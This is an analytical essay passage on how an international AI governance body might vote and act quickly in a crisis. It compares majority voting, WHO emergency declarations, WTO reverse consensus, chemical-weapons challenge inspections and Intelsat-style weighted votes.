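A government that believes advanced AI will decide which country leads the world has a lot to lose by halting its companies. It may also doubt that future cooperation will be worth much. Suppose it values the next decision at 90 percent of the present one, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that some country will have gained a decisive lead in AI by then and will no longer need the body. Its discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.72. In the example with five governments, an outvoted member needed a discount factor of about 0.75 to comply, so this government would defect if outvoted.

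A danger that every government recognises has the opposite effect, because governments that agree more often are more willing to comply with majority decisions. When the five governments agreed on half of all proposals, the discount factor needed for compliance fell to 0.68, so a government with a factor of 0.72 would comply. Under the theory, whether majority voting would fail in an AI crisis therefore depends on whether the crisis frightens governments more than it tempts them not to comply.

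It is hard to know in advance which would happen. A visible disaster would bring governments closer together than a warning from scientists would, but it might come too late. The UN panel said in its preliminary report in July 2026 that governments need evidence before they act, but may have lost the chance by the time the evidence is clear (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)).

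Governments that fear the same thing can also disagree about what to do. A country with no large AI company gives up almost nothing by voting for a halt. The leading country risks losing its lead, and may suspect that the others are exaggerating the danger to catch up. The second-placed country might accept a halt for everyone but refuse one that it thought the leader could evade. Governments that trusted each other's intentions and could check each other's data centres would find it easier to accept being outvoted, but they would also have less need to vote.

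### What could a majority power speed up?

The best case for a majority power is for decisions on which the main AI countries already agree. Suppose 12 countries host nearly all of the world's AI computing power, and 11 of them want a common form for reporting incidents. The twelfth has no strong objection, but it holds out for a concession on chip exports. Under unanimity, the other 11 must grant the concession or wait. If nine votes are enough, they can adopt the form immediately. The twelfth will probably use it too, since its companies would rather fill in one form than two.

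A majority power is also useful for technical updates, because AI changes too quickly for governments to renegotiate a treaty each time a number in it goes out of date. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses special risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The Commission can change this threshold by itself, and the new number takes effect after three months unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The governments need a qualified majority to object, so one government alone cannot block the change, and nobody has to organise a vote if most are content.

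A worldwide body could use tacit acceptance in the same way and let countries opt out of changes they could not accept. An opt-out would make little sense for a halt, but it would let most countries go ahead with reporting rules and testing methods.

The power might also help without being used, as it seems to have done in the European Community of the 1970s, but only if the threat of a vote is believable. Few diplomats would expect a vote to force the United States to close a data centre, so the threat would have little influence on the Americans in talks about a halt. It might have more influence on a mid-sized country that was blocking an agreement between the United States and China.

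A majority power can speed up decisions only if the body already exists when the crisis comes. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, but the IAEA's statute did not come into force until July 1957, even though the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the agency. Governments negotiating a new AI treaty could lose more time arguing about its voting rule than the rule would save. Every country also has to consent to join, so the first decision, and probably the hardest, which is to create the body, would still need the agreement of the countries that matter most.

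### Three rules that avoid waiting for a majority

Some treaties speed up decisions by not requiring a majority. They let an official or a single government start a process, or they let a step go ahead unless many governments stop it.

**Emergencies at the World Health Organization.** The WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is an international public health emergency. The Director-General must consult the country concerned and a committee of experts but does not need their agreement or a vote of the WHO's members. Between 2009 and 2024, Directors-General declared eight such emergencies.

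Under this rule, the WHO has sometimes acted quickly. In 2009 it declared an emergency over a new strain of influenza within days of learning that it was spreading in Mexico and the United States. When the pandemic turned out to be mild, critics accused the organisation of overreacting. In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox, a disease related to smallpox. Nine members of the expert committee were against the declaration and six were in favour, so a majority vote in the committee would have prevented it.

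But a single official can hesitate too. The WHO knew of the Ebola outbreak in Guinea by March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. Internal messages obtained by the Associated Press showed that WHO officials had worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. One person can decide faster than 190 governments but still depends on them for money and access.

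A declaration also obliges governments to do very little, because the recommendations it allows the Director-General to issue are not binding. Tedros declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, when there were 98 known cases outside China. An independent panel later called February 2020 a "lost month", because most governments waited to see what would happen. Many also restricted travel against the WHO's advice, and the United States has since left the organisation.

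An AI official with a similar power could declare a serious incident and ask for records within hours, but would first have to know about the incident. The WHO's rules require governments to notify it within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The Medicare breach suggests that an AI body would need a similar rule for companies.

Under the GATT, the losing government could block the adoption of a ruling against it. In 1995 the WTO introduced reverse consensus, under which a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Members have since adopted several hundred rulings and have never rejected one this way.

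This is the most thoroughly tested of the three rules, but governments that lose a case can now get around it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Members still appoint those judges by ordinary consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. An AI treaty could have the same weakness if, for example, inspections were automatic but every member had to approve each inspector.

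The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 41 members, has 12 hours to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Stopping one takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The inspection therefore goes ahead if 11 members do not vote.

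The inspected country cannot refuse the inspection and must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. But it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by covering equipment or limiting inspectors to certain rooms.

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. The possibility of one may have deterred some cheating, though the record would not show it. The rule removed the delay that other governments could cause, but it did not remove the likely reasons governments avoid making requests: they might have to reveal their intelligence sources, inspectors might find nothing, and the accused might demand an inspection in return.

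Its deadlines have also never been tested on a government determined to keep inspectors out. In April 2018 inspectors from the same organisation went to Syria, under a different procedure, to investigate a suspected chemical attack in the town of Douma. They reached Damascus a week after the attack and had to wait another week to visit the first site. Syria and Russia said the wait was for security reasons, while Western governments suspected them of obstruction.

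In 108 hours, an AI company could delete records or copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and send them elsewhere, but it could not move a large data centre. Inspectors making a challenge inspection might therefore discover that a company had more chips than it had declared, but not what it had used them for the week before, unless the chips or the building kept records that the company could not alter.

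None of the three rules lets anyone order a halt to an activity. Governments could write one that let an official order a seven-day pause, which would lapse unless a majority extended it. The main drawback would be false alarms. If one alarm in ten were justified, developers would lose 70 days of training for every real danger the official caught. That loss would be small compared with the danger of a system nobody could control, but large compared with that of another breach like the one in Australia. Opponents would also ask who chooses the official.

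### Voting rules in proposals for AI bodies

Proposals for an international AI body tend to describe what it would do in more detail than how it would vote. In May 2023, the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA, with the power to inspect the most capable systems and restrict their use. If governments also copied the IAEA's voting rule, a majority could find a country in breach but could not make it admit inspectors, the same problem the IAEA's board had with Iran.

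People who write about AI governance often discuss the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, who presented it, wanted an international authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, refused to give up its veto. On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was quick, but the Soviet Union, which would have had to comply, had not agreed to the plan. Nothing came of it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

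The most detailed discussion of weighted voting for AI is *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. The paper suggests modelling an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) on Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States could have built the satellite system alone, but it gave up some control to get other countries' support.

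Under Intelsat's first agreement, each member's votes depended on its investment. At the start the United States had 61 percent of the votes, Western European countries together had 30.5 percent, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent. An important decision needed the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5 percentage points. The United States could not reach this with Canada, Australia and Japan alone, so it had to persuade some Europeans. But for certain decisions the extra share fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, and the United States could then go ahead without any European votes.

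This declining threshold could be useful in a crisis because it gives members time to look for wider agreement and prevents a minority from gaining anything by waiting. An AI body could use a wait of 72 hours instead of 60 days. But the largest member would have little reason to negotiate seriously if it knew that the threshold was about to fall.

Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, ended the American majority by limiting any one member to 40 percent of the votes. Important decisions normally required two thirds, so a member with the full 40 percent needed almost 27 percentage points more from other members. Partners in an AI project might ask for similar rules once they felt less dependent on American technology, or demand them before joining.

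Critics of a joint Western project worry more about concentrating power than about the project's voting rule. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) argues that merging the Western efforts would remove the competition that keeps any one developer in check, and might provoke China to race harder. Weighted votes would restrain the United States only if its partners were willing to vote against it, and they would not restrain China at all. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival organisation, which did no great harm because two satellite systems can operate side by side. Two rival projects to build the most powerful AI could be much more dangerous, and the members of one could not vote to halt the other.

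*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and track the chips. Those two countries would have to agree first, so the hardest decision would come before the treaty. Members would then mainly need quick procedures for checking compliance and updating the limits. The obvious objection is that the American government has rejected much weaker forms of international control.

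Rival powers can belong to a body with weighted votes. ITER, the project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France, includes the EU, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. The EU, which pays the most, has about 45 percent of the votes, and no other member has more than about 10 percent. But the members must agree unanimously to choose the Director-General, approve the budget, change how they share the costs or admit a new member.
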